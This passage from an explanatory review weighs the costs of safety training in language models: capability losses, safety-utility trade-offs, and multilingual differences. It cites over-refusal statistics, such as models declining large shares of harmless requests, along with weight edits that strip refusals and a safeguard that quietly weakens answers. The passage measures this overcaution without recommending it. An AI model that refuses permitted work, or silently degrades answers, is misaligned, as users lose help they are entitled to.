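The loss from SafeChain is smaller and less certain, and Huang and colleagues give no error bars. On AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, the model fell from 12 correct answers to 9. On GPQA, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, it lost 7 points, with a standard error of about 5 if the two scores are treated as independent. Only the 4-point drop on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark is about twice its standard error.

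Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with two other reasoning models. Training on SafeChain cut LIMO32B's score from 49.5% to 41.4% and raised its rate of harmful answers from 29.5% to 30.5%, so the model did better on both measures before the training. DeepSeek32B's score fell by only 1 point, but its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%, a smaller drop than s1.1-32B's. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek32B's score fell so little because the SafeChain data, written by another DeepSeek model, resembled what DeepSeek32B would have written itself.

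*ThinkSafe* (2026) builds on a similar idea by having the model write its own safety examples, and reports favourable trade-offs on two families of open models. It also cautions that closeness to the model's own writing, measured by KL divergence, doesn't determine the result by itself.

### Changing less of the model

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same DirectRefusal data and largely avoided the loss. Their method was low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

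$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The matrix $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the correction can change a layer's output in at most $r$ independent directions. The factor α scales the correction. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that $r = 1$ was enough to make the model refuse. By their measure, fine-tuning all the weights changed most layers in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions.

The researchers saved a copy of the model after every pass through the data, five for full fine-tuning and ten for LoRA, giving a curve for each method. Their baselines were three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They tested safety on two sets of harmful questions and capability on four tests of maths, science and coding. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to the original level, with slight losses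 in some cases and gains in others. Because both methods used the same data, most of the loss from full fine-tuning can't have been necessary for learning to refuse harmful questions.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also analyse a simplified linear model. In it, full fine-tuning wipes out the original skill, while the loss from LoRA is at most about

$$C \cdot \frac{r - r_{\text{safety}}}{d_{\text{skill}}}.$$

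Here $C$ is roughly the error of a model that has none of the skill, $r_{\text{safety}}$ is the number of directions the safety task needs, and $d_{\text{skill}}$ measures how many directions the original skill is spread over. If $r$ exceeds $r_{\text{safety}}$ by one, the bound is 1% of $C$ for a skill spread over 100 directions and 50% for a skill spread over two. The analysis assumes that the safety task's directions are at right angles to the skill's, which is much like assuming that Young's tax rate is zero.

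The formula suggests that LoRA should protect simple skills less well than complex ones. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman checked this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between refusals and instruction following. That fits the theory, but this model is also much smaller than the others, which might explain the result. The study did not cover jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

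Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, found a severe loss of capability when they used LoRA for safety training. In three chat models, they applied it to the attention heads, which relate each word to earlier ones. They trained on 10,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. On Llama-3.1-8B, average safety on three tests rose from 67.2% to 90.6%, but the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 87.4% to 20.8%.

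Cai and colleagues then tried training only a quarter of the heads. They gave each head a conflict score, which is high when safety and capability training would push the head's weights in opposite directions and general skills depend on the head more than refusals do. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Heads trained | Average safety | Average capability on four tests | Capability points lost per safety point gained |
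| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.2% | 66.1% | – |
| All | 90.6% | 36.8% | 1.25 |
| Quarter with the highest conflict scores | 91.8% | 56.0% | 0.41 |
| Random quarter | 94.4% | 57.8% | 0.30 |
| Quarter with the lowest conflict scores | 92.6% | 61.3% | 0.19 |

Most of the improvement came from training fewer heads, since training a random quarter of them recovered 21 of the 29 points lost. The random quarter was also slightly safer than the chosen one, so neither was better on both safety and capability. The choice of heads mattered more on Qwen2.5-7B, where the quarter with the lowest scores beat the random quarter on both averages. The ratio in the last column can favour an intervention that barely improves safety and barely reduces capability.

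### Restricting the direction of training

Another approach leaves all the weights trainable but limits how they can move. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, fed 1,000 general examples through a model and recorded the inputs that each layer received as a matrix $K$. They then allowed only changes Δ for which $\Delta K = 0$. For such a change,

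$$(W + \Delta)K = WK,$$

so the layer's output on the recorded inputs stays the same. In practice hardly any direction is completely unused, so Niu and colleagues set a threshold and treat the nearly unused ones as free. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it doesn't cover inputs that differ from the recorded ones.

The evaluation covered two chat models on seven safety and seven capability benchmarks. After safety training, attacks from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 0.5% of the time, down from 13.8%. None of the model's capability scores fell by more than 0.1 points, and four rose. Llama3-8B-Instruct lost less than a point on most capability benchmarks but about 3 points on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares its answers with another model's.

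The usual way to limit forgetting in reinforcement learning is to penalise KL divergence from the reference model. In Niu and colleagues' experiments, training without that penalty made the model safe but less capable, while training with it preserved capability but lost much of the safety. Their own method did well on both, but it also has a strength parameter, the number of recorded examples, and their main comparison uses only one setting. When they increased that number from 500 to 2,000, capability improved and safety declined, because more recorded inputs leave fewer free directions.

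Several safety tests left little room for improvement. Before any training, attacks on Qwen succeeded 1.3% of the time on one benchmark and 3.0% on another. The comparisons with rival methods are also a problem, because Niu and colleagues ran the rivals from their official scripts. One rival, SafeRLHF, raised the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Qwen from 13.8% to 32.3% and cut its MATH score from 74.8% to 44.6%. Since SafeRLHF more than doubled the success of attacks, its settings were probably wrong for Qwen, and beating it is weak evidence that another method works well.

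Niu and colleagues do give error bars, which they describe as standard deviations over three runs. On GSM8K, however, the bars almost exactly match what the sampling formula gives for its 1,319 questions. They probably reflect the choice of questions rather than the variation between training runs, which could be larger.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues restrict the training steps themselves. At each step, training computes a gradient $g$, which gives the direction in weight space that changes the safety objective fastest. They use up to 200 examples of each of a few general skills to find the directions that matter most to those skills, and collect them in a matrix $U$. They then subtract the part of the gradient that lies along those directions:

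$$\tilde g = g - UU^{\top}g.$$

For a very small step, this leaves the model's performance on the chosen examples unchanged. Larger steps can still reduce performance, as can steps that affect a skill the examples don't cover. The model originally scored 3.3% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It scored 1.9% when the examples covered only helpfulness and 3.2% when they covered only truthfulness, but in the second case it was worse at following instructions.

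The headline result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an "average gain" of 42.7% with the projection, compared with 34.0% without it. This figure is the average percentage change over ten tests, four of which measure safety. Because each change is relative to the original score, the average depends heavily on tests where that score was low. The model originally got 3.3% of SimpleQA questions right. Ordinary safety training reduced this to 0.5%, while the projection kept it at 3.0%. That 2.5-point difference accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points that the projection added to the average gain. On Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole improvement. Sun, Zhang and colleagues advise readers not to rely on the aggregate alone.

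Plain averages of the published scores give a clearer comparison. The rows below are for Qwen after two rounds of safety training, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Method | Average of four safety tests | Average of six capability tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety training | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| Ordinary safety training | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| With weight averaging | 77.6 | 54.5 |
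| With LoRA | 89.2 | 42.9 |
| With general data mixed in | 73.7 | 54.1 |
| With gradient projection | 87.8 | 55.0 |

The projection reduces the capability loss from 5.1 points to 1.9 and lowers safety by about half a point. Most of the improvement is in instruction following, where the score fell by 12 points with ordinary training and by less than 1 with the projection. Sun, Zhang and colleagues give no error bars, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. LoRA had the largest loss in the table, which is further evidence that it doesn't prevent capability loss in general.

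Gradient projection dominates both weight averaging and data mixing here. But each method was tested at only one setting, and weight averaging can be adjusted to trade safety against capability. On Llama, neither projection nor weight averaging dominated the other, because weight averaging left the model slightly more capable but 7 points less safe.

### Weight averaging and calibration

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested weight averaging at many settings. They took the raw and chat versions of several open models and merged them. In its simplest form the merge is

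$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{raw}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{chat}},$$

although their main results use a variant that follows a curve between the two models instead of a straight line. They made nine merges of each pair, with λ from 0.1 to 0.9.

The study measured calibration as well as accuracy. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, taken over groups of answers with similar confidence. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the chat version of Gemma-3-12B was only 2.5 points less accurate than the raw version, but its calibration error was 0.53, compared with 0.02 for the raw version. Across all seven models compared on that exam, accuracy rose slightly in some and fell slightly in others, but every chat version was badly overconfident.

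However, the baseline is the raw model, so the comparison can't separate the calibration lost to safety training from that lost to the rest of the chat model's training.

Hu and colleagues report that some merged models were more accurate and better calibrated than the chat model. The table also includes their results on instruction following and on ToxiGen, a safety test based on toxic statements about groups of people.

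| Gemma-3-12B | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | Instruction following | ToxiGen safety score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw model (λ = 0) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| λ = 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 43.3 |
| λ = 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| Chat model (λ = 1) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

At λ = 0.4, the merge dominates the chat model on accuracy and calibration, but it loses nearly half of the instruction following and all of the safety gain. Even at λ = 0.9, it loses about two thirds of the safety gain. The merge therefore doesn't dominate the chat model when the comparison includes safety. Using the same questions to pick the most accurate of nine merges and to measure its accuracy also somewhat exaggerates the accuracy gain.

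Hu and colleagues argue that merging creates no new risk, because anyone can already download the raw model. This argument is reasonable for someone publishing another open model. But a company that replaces its chat model with a merge would be giving its users a less safe product than the one they had. Hu and colleagues do warn developers to run thorough safety tests before using a merged model.

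### Safety through pretraining data

Tice and colleagues had an unusually clean baseline because they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, and then gave them all the same further training. The average loss in capability was small, but changes on individual tests were larger. When the documents were present throughout pretraining, the model's score fell from 85% to 74% on an easy science test and from 66% to 55% on a test of physical common sense, but did not fall on instruction following.

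Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining reduced capability less. In one version, Tice and colleagues used them only in an extra stage that made up the last 1% of training. After the later safety training, this model chose the misaligned action in 15.2% of scenarios, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen the documents throughout. It averaged 47% on the capability tests instead of 45%, so each model did better on one of the two measures. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 6 points below the baseline's.

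Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so Tice and colleagues trained only one per condition. Their error bars cover only the safety tests and show how much the answers vary with the wording of the prompt. Two models trained on the same data might differ by a point or two on the capability tests. The baseline also had an advantage because the creators of its web data had selected the data for good results on several of these tests, so almost any addition could have lowered the scores.

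### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Baseline | Safety tests | Capability tests | Settings compared | Error bars in the main results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | Three reasoning models | 1 | 3 for one model, 1 for the others | One per dataset | None |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Three reasoning models | 2 | 4 | 5 or 10 per method | None |
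| Cai and colleagues | Three chat models | 3 | 4 | One per choice of heads | None |
| Niu and colleagues | Two chat models | 7 | 7 | One | Yes |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | Two chat models | 4 | 6 | One per method | None |
| Hu and colleagues | Raw models | 2 | 5, plus calibration | Nine merges per pair | None |
| Tice and colleagues | Model trained without the added documents | 1, with 4,174 scenarios | 7 | Four | Safety tests only |
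| Sun, Liu and colleagues | Four reasoning models | 4 | 5 (1 for the largest model) | One | None |

Before any further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 81.7% on GSM8K in Niu and colleagues' tests and 91.0% in Cai and colleagues'. Differences in prompts, scoring or the choice of questions could explain the gap. It is larger than most of the capability losses measured in these studies, so a "before" score from one study can't be compared with an "after" score from another.

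The type of test matters even more. When Cai and colleagues trained all of Qwen's attention heads, its GSM8K score fell from 91.0% to 24.2%, but its MMLU score fell only from 68.6% to 67.8%. A study that used only MMLU would have found a loss of less than 1 point. GSM8K required a written solution, whereas they tested MMLU by looking at which answer the model would give next. The model seems to have kept its knowledge but lost much of its ability to work through a problem, or its habit of doing so.

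*Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that handle images. Safety training mainly lowered scores on tests that need extended reasoning, while scores on simple questions about pictures stayed largely the same. One possible explanation is that safety training changes how a model responds more readily than what it knows. Ulurmak and Kurban find some support for this in selected models, but not enough to call it a general rule. They conclude that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss is unavoidable.

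### Reports of no tax

In November 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues reported a method that they say effectively eliminates the capability loss from safety training. They train a reasoning model on safety examples together with maths, coding and general problems. Whenever the safety gradient would make the model worse at reasoning, they remove the conflicting part. The average score on five capability tests rose by 1.5 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell by 0.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model and rose by 0.5 for a 14-billion-parameter model.

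The last of those gains depends on a single AIME problem. The model with 14 billion parameters solved 20 of the 30 problems before training and 21 after, and if it had solved one fewer after training, its average would have fallen slightly. The model with 7 billion parameters dropped from 39.8% to 33.7% on a coding test, which the averages don't show. The largest model, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on MMLU, the only capability test in its main results.

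The baseline is a more serious problem, because the safety-trained models also had extra training on general reasoning data, which the original models did not. A gain from that data could hide a loss from the safety training. When Sun, Liu and colleagues removed the general reasoning data, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH-500, compared with 93.1% with the data and 92.8% before any safety training. The right comparison would be a model trained on the same reasoning data but no safety examples. Their derivation uses that baseline, defining the tax of one training step as the difference between an update on reasoning data alone and an update on both kinds of data. But their main capability results use the original model as the baseline.

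The method also made the model refuse more harmless requests, which none of the five capability tests can detect. On three sets of such requests, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% on average, and the safety-trained model refused 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this only to 22.3%.

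## How is the cost of refusals and filters measured in deployed models?

Capability tests like those of Sun, Liu and colleagues don't detect over-refusal because a maths problem contains nothing that would trigger a refusal. To measure it, researchers need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Requests that only look harmful

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe requests that resemble harmful ones, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some have a harmless target, such as weeds the user wants to kill, and others are about video games or historical events. *XSTest* also includes 200 harmful counterparts that change the wording as little as possible, for example by asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process. These are needed to identify models that answer everything, since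 such models would score perfectly on the safe requests.

Two people sorted each answer into full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. In a typical partial refusal, the model objects to "killing time" at an airport and then suggests ways to pass the time. Any direct attempt to answer counted as full compliance, even if it was inaccurate or irrelevant.

With its original system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless requests and partly refused another 21.6%. Its over-refusal rate was therefore 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. These results are now out of date. Within a year, Llama 3 could answer nearly all 250 requests.

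Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automatically built a larger and harder test, *OR-Bench*. An open model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests in ten categories, such as privacy and violence, and rewrote each one into five harmless requests that other models might still refuse. Three language models then voted on whether each rewritten request was harmless, and 80,000 requests passed. Cui and colleagues also collected a hard subset of about 1,000 requests that several of the largest or newest models had refused. They scored the full set by searching for typical refusal phrases and used GPT-4 as the judge for the hard subset. On samples, the results of the two methods differed by 2.4% for one model and 1.2% for another.

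Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set. Its ordinary users saw nothing like that, because requests drawn at random from standard datasets produce very few refusals, as Cui and colleagues point out. Suppose a share $b$ of a model's traffic is borderline, and the model refuses a share $r_b$ of the borderline requests and $r_o$ of the other harmless ones. Its over-refusal rate on harmless traffic is then

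$$r = b\,r_b + (1-b)\,r_o.$$

If one request in 1,000 is borderline, a model that refuses 20% of borderline requests and 0.01% of the rest refuses about 0.03% of all requests. At a toxicology laboratory where half the requests are borderline, the same model refuses about 10%. OR-Bench estimates the refusal rate $r_b$ for one kind of borderline request, but the share of requests that are borderline, $b$, has to come from usage data.

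Refusals determined which requests went into the hard subset, so a model that took part in the selection will tend to look worse than an equally cautious model that did not. This may be why Llama-2-70B refused slightly less of the full set than its smaller versions did, but more of the hard subset. Selecting by refusals also favours requests mislabelled as harmless, which a good model should refuse. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the requests that pass the vote could be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that would be up to about 1,400 requests, more than the whole hard subset contains. Unless someone removes the harmful requests by hand, some of the measured over-refusal will be correct behaviour.

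Across 32 models available in 2024, those that rejected more harmful requests also rejected more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The models differed in much more than their safety training, so safety training may not explain all of this correlation. Newer models generally rejected fewer harmless requests than their predecessors, so the trade-off was not fixed.

### The same model with its refusals removed

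A refusal rate counts every answer as equally useful. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared the answers themselves. They took four open models and paired each with a version whose refusal behaviour other developers had removed by editing the weights, without any further training. Both versions answered the same harmless but sensitive-looking requests, 100 each from XSTest, OR-Bench and the hard subset, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful, seeing each pair in both orders. The "safety cost" in language $L$ is

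$$\text{Cost}_L = \Pr(\text{edited version preferred} \mid L),$$

so a cost of 50% means that neither version was better overall.

Yoon and colleagues chose these requests because they argue that the usual study design would miss a loss of usefulness on legitimate questions about sensitive subjects, even with perfect benchmarks. Researchers usually test safety on harmful requests and usefulness on ordinary tasks such as maths. Ordinary tasks seldom trigger a model's safety behaviour, so they can show whether the model has lost skills but not how it responds to legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

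The paper's main finding is that refusals and filters consistently burden people who use other languages more than people who use English. The published averages show this for two of the four models.

| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in the other five languages | Difference in points | Difference when both answers are of similar length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 | +13.3 |
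| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B (without written reasoning) | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 | −5.9 |

With 300 requests per language, each cost has a standard error of at most about 3 points, so chance can't explain the gaps for Gemma and Qwen2.5. The choice of judge probably doesn't explain them either, since using a stronger model, GPT-5.2, on a sample gave similar gaps. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese also picked the same winner as GPT-5-mini 88–93% of the time when neither called a tie.

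On the hard subset, most of the extra cost comes from refusals. Gemma refused 22% of these requests in English and 53% in Vietnamese, and the cost rose from 24% to 54%. On the ordinary OR-Bench requests, Gemma refused only 1% in English and 6% in Korean, but the cost rose from 7.5% to 33%, so most of that increase must come from cases where both versions answered. Yoon and colleagues had another model label the judge's reasons in such cases. The most common reasons were that the preferred answer was more practical or covered more, followed by accuracy and clarity.

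One example is a request for steps to test security cameras. The released model gave ten steps, the edited version gave fourteen, and the judge slightly preferred the longer list. Safety training may not have caused this difference, since two answers from the same model can differ as much. Such random differences average out over hundreds of comparisons, so the totals are better evidence than any single pair.

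### Is the edited version a fair baseline?

Most of the costs are below 50%, which means that the released model usually gave the better answer. Gemma's cost of 17.5% in English does not mean that it lost 17.5% of its usefulness. The edited versions did badly partly because the editing damaged them. On ordinary multilingual tests, Gemma's average fell from 66.0 to 62.2 and Qwen3's from 69.2 to 65.5, while Llama and Qwen2.5 lost less than a point. Comparing the released models with these weakened versions makes safety training seem to have reduced usefulness less than it did.

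Comparing languages avoids this problem only if the editing damaged the model equally in each language, which may not be true for Gemma. The edited version's answers were typically 0.71 times as long as the released model's in English, but 0.94 to 1.07 times as long in the other languages. Gemma's low cost in English may therefore be partly due to the edited version's unusually short English answers. Restricting the comparison to answers of similar length cuts the gap from 19.3 points to 13.3.

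Yoon and colleagues also ran the comparison on 300 ordinary instructions that shouldn't trigger any safety behaviour. Qwen2.5's gap disappeared (−0.1 points), which supports their argument against using ordinary tasks alone. Gemma's gap shrank to 6.2 points. Refusals of borderline requests can hardly explain what remains, so perhaps a third of Gemma's original gap has some other cause.

In the cleanest check, Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of the raw Qwen3-8B, rather than an edited model, on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. They added 20,000 general examples in several languages for one copy and 20,000 English safety examples for the other. The cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages (they left out Korean because the small models wrote it badly). English also had the higher cost in the edited Qwen3-32B, which is reassuring about the editing. But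 Qwen3 is the family in which English has the higher cost, and nobody has run this check on the headline finding for Gemma and Qwen2.5. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because one copy was trained on more English and the other on more general instructions.

A second claim, that many languages suffer a "double penalty" of weaker protection and higher cost, depends even more on the baseline. Yoon and colleagues measure protection by how far the rate of unsafe answers drops from the edited version of a model to the released one. For Qwen2.5, it drops from 66.0% to 6.7% in English and from 60.0% to 3.2% in Thai. Thai counts as less well protected because the drop is smaller, even though the released model gives unsafe answers less often in Thai. Residual risk should be measured on the released model alone.

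There is good evidence that safety training makes two large models lose more usefulness in other languages than in English on sensitive-looking requests, though the size of the difference is uncertain for Gemma. Llama shows no such difference, and Qwen3 shows a larger loss in English.

### A gap between two kinds of question

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, define "safety tax" differently again, as the refusal rate on sensitive questions minus the rate on benign ones. They put questions from two opinion surveys to 26 models and compared the answers with those of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The 29 sensitive questions covered subjects such as domestic violence and religious tolerance, and the 47 benign ones covered subjects such as the importance of family. Models trained to follow instructions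 refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones, a tax of 11.5 points.

This tax is the difference between refusal rates on two sets of questions, so its baseline is the second set rather than a model without safety training. If training raised refusals from zero to 20% on both sets, the tax would be zero, although users would have lost a fifth of their answers. The subtraction also removes the cost of the models' refusals on 12.4% of benign questions. A tax of 11.5 points measured this way is therefore not comparable to an 11.5-point drop in a benchmark score or a safety cost of 11.5%.

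Another of their results is closer to a before-and-after comparison. The open model OLMo-32B's refusal rate on the sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 18.6% and then 35.7% across three successive training stages. Those stages also taught things other than safety, so safety training may not account for the whole rise.

Zahraei and colleagues also examined what models would have answered when they refused, using the probabilities the models had assigned to the possible survey answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the human average, these hidden answers to sensitive questions scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely. They call this the "alignment veto", because the model seems to have the information but withholds it. If so, the problem is over-refusal, not lost ability. However, the difference is small, and the two scores come from different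 questions. The gap in average match also disappeared when they widened the sensitive group to 222 questions.

### What developers report

In June 2026, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on requests related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. It put Opus 5's rate among the lowest of any recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive subjects. The model also gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, so its low refusal rate may have come with some loss of safety.

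The September result applies to Mythos 5.1, which is available only to vetted users. Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, has the same weights but stricter filters for biology and cybersecurity. The test therefore measured the model's learned refusals but not what those filters block. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that Fable's filters still block some harmless uses, though with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

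The refusal and fallback rates reported for Fable 5 depend heavily on the unit of counting. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, saw refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks to the older model on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. In a statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. A LessWrong post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, gives a rate of 0.03% of queries for the separate safeguard on AI development.

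| Fable 5 safeguard | Unit | Share affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and cybersecurity filters | Vals AI's questions on those subjects | Nearly 100% |
| Filters with fallback | Tasks in Artificial Analysis's index | About 8% |
| Filters with fallback | User sessions | Under 5% |
| AI development safeguard | Queries | 0.03% |

The session figure is hard to apply to any one user. If every request had the same chance of a fallback and a session had 20 requests, a session rate of 5% would mean that about 0.26% of requests fell back. An agent that made 200 requests in one session would then have about a 40% chance of at least one fallback. But fallbacks cluster by subject. A novelist might never see one, while almost all of a biologist's requests fell back at launch. Usage data also can't include people who gave up on the model after the first day.

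The cost of filters is easier to measure because a developer can switch them off. Running Fable and Mythos on the same requests would nearly isolate the cost of Fable's extra filters, since the comparison involves no edited weights or differences in training. Outside testers couldn't do this for Fable 5 because Mythos 5 wasn't publicly available. Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5, one that accepted fallback answers from the older model and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The difference between those scores measures the value of the fallback, not the cost of the filter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity to apply for Mythos. Organisations with access to both models could run the comparison on their own work.

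*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier Anthropic filters for inputs and outputs, trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. The filters raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in the sample. On synthetic attacks, they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. A successor, Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026), had a refusal rate of 0.05% on live traffic. Both refusal figures are far below the rates for Fable 5 on biology questions, partly because ordinary use seldom triggers a narrow filter for weapons questions. The average refusal rate over all traffic would be low even if such a filter blocked most of the legitimate questions close to the ones it is meant to block.

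The acceptable rate of false positives also depends on what happens after a flag. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse after it has answered. On Fable 5, the monitor flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the stronger classifier is always right, then in a million conversations the monitor would flag 780 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, or about 13 false alarms for each correct flag. Since the user already has the answer, a false alarm takes up review time and reduces privacy somewhat. A filter with the same false-positive rate would block answers in 1% of harmless conversations.

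A safeguard can also burden people who never trigger it. The LessWrong post makes this argument about the AI development safeguard, which Anthropic had designed to weaken answers without telling the user. Only 0.1% of organisations had triggered it, but if 10% or 50% suspect that it has affected them, each odd answer about machine learning makes them wonder whether the safeguard has weakened it. The 10% and 50% figures are hypothetical. A survey could measure the actual share, but counting triggers could not.

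### Answers that leave something out

In 2025 OpenAI changed how its models handle dual-use requests, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. Earlier models learned to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes the new method, used for GPT-5, in which training is based on the safety of the answer instead. The model learns to be as helpful as it can within the safety rules, for example by explaining a subject in general terms and leaving out dangerous detail. Yuan and colleagues report that this made answers safer, particularly on dual-use requests, and more helpful, and that the remaining failures were less severe.

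A safe completion is usually better for the user than a refusal, but any lost usefulness is harder to measure. Under XSTest's scoring rules, a vague answer to a harmless question counts as full compliance. If a developer replaced every refusal with a vague answer, its over-refusal rate would fall to zero, whether or not users got what they needed. Refusal rates from before and after such a change are therefore not comparable. Users may also not notice that detail is missing, whereas a refusal is obvious.

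Pairwise comparison with a good baseline can detect what a model's answers leave out. Yoon and colleagues considered the ideal baseline to be a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions but has no safety training. They used edited models instead because developers don't release helpful-only versions. Anthropic has a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, and it has let outside evaluators test its models with and without harmlessness training to assess their risks. Giving the same pairs of models harmless requests in several languages would show how much safety training removes from their answers.

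## Can the cost be stated in compute?

Refusal rates, win rates and benchmark points have no common unit, so a developer can't add them up or compare them with a budget. Compute might provide one, because AI companies buy it and know what it costs. Leike suggested counting the extra compute that an aligned model needs to match the original. Researchers who change a model's training data usually ask instead how much less compute would have been enough to train an unmodified model to the modified model's level. The share of compute lost this way is the compute penalty.

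### From loss to compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text that it didn't see in training, so lower is better. Loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Researchers train several unmodified models of different sizes and fit a curve to the results, often of the form

$$L(C) = \alpha\,C^{-\beta},$$

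where $C$ is compute and the fit supplies α and β. Suppose a modified model used compute $C$ and ended with loss $L'$. The researchers find the smaller amount of compute, $C'$, at which the curve for unmodified models reaches $L'$. Then

$$\text{penalty} = 1 - \frac{C'}{C} = 1 - \left(\frac{L(C)}{L'}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If β is 0.05 and the modified model's loss is 2% higher than the unmodified model's, $C'/C$ is $1.02^{-20}$, or 0.67. The intervention is therefore equivalent to cutting compute by a third. This is much larger than the change in loss because β is small, so even slight improvements in loss take a lot of compute. With a β of 0.1, the same 2% increase would be equivalent to cutting compute by only 18%.

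With a 33% compute penalty, a modified model performs like an unmodified one trained with 67% of the compute. To make up the loss, the developer needs 1/0.67, or about 1.5, times the original compute, assuming modified models improve with compute at the same rate as unmodified ones. Leike would call that a tax of roughly 50%, so a 33% penalty and a 50% tax can describe the same intervention.

A loss of compute can also be converted into money and time, unlike a drop of two points on a science exam. If a company's training compute grew fourfold every year, losing a third of it would set the company back by about three and a half months.

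The steep conversion from loss to compute also magnifies measurement errors. At a β of 0.05, a 0.1% error in the loss shifts the equivalent compute by 2%, so a compute penalty of a few percent is meaningful only if the researchers measured the loss very precisely.

### Removing biology from a small model

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep them from learning biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared two data filters with a method they call selective gradient masking. The weak filter removed articles that a classifier had labelled as biology. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

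Masking keeps all the articles but controls which parameters learn from them. In each block of the network, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. The reserved parameters were off for a tenth of the other articles, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved parameters to zero, which deleted most of what the model had learned about biology.

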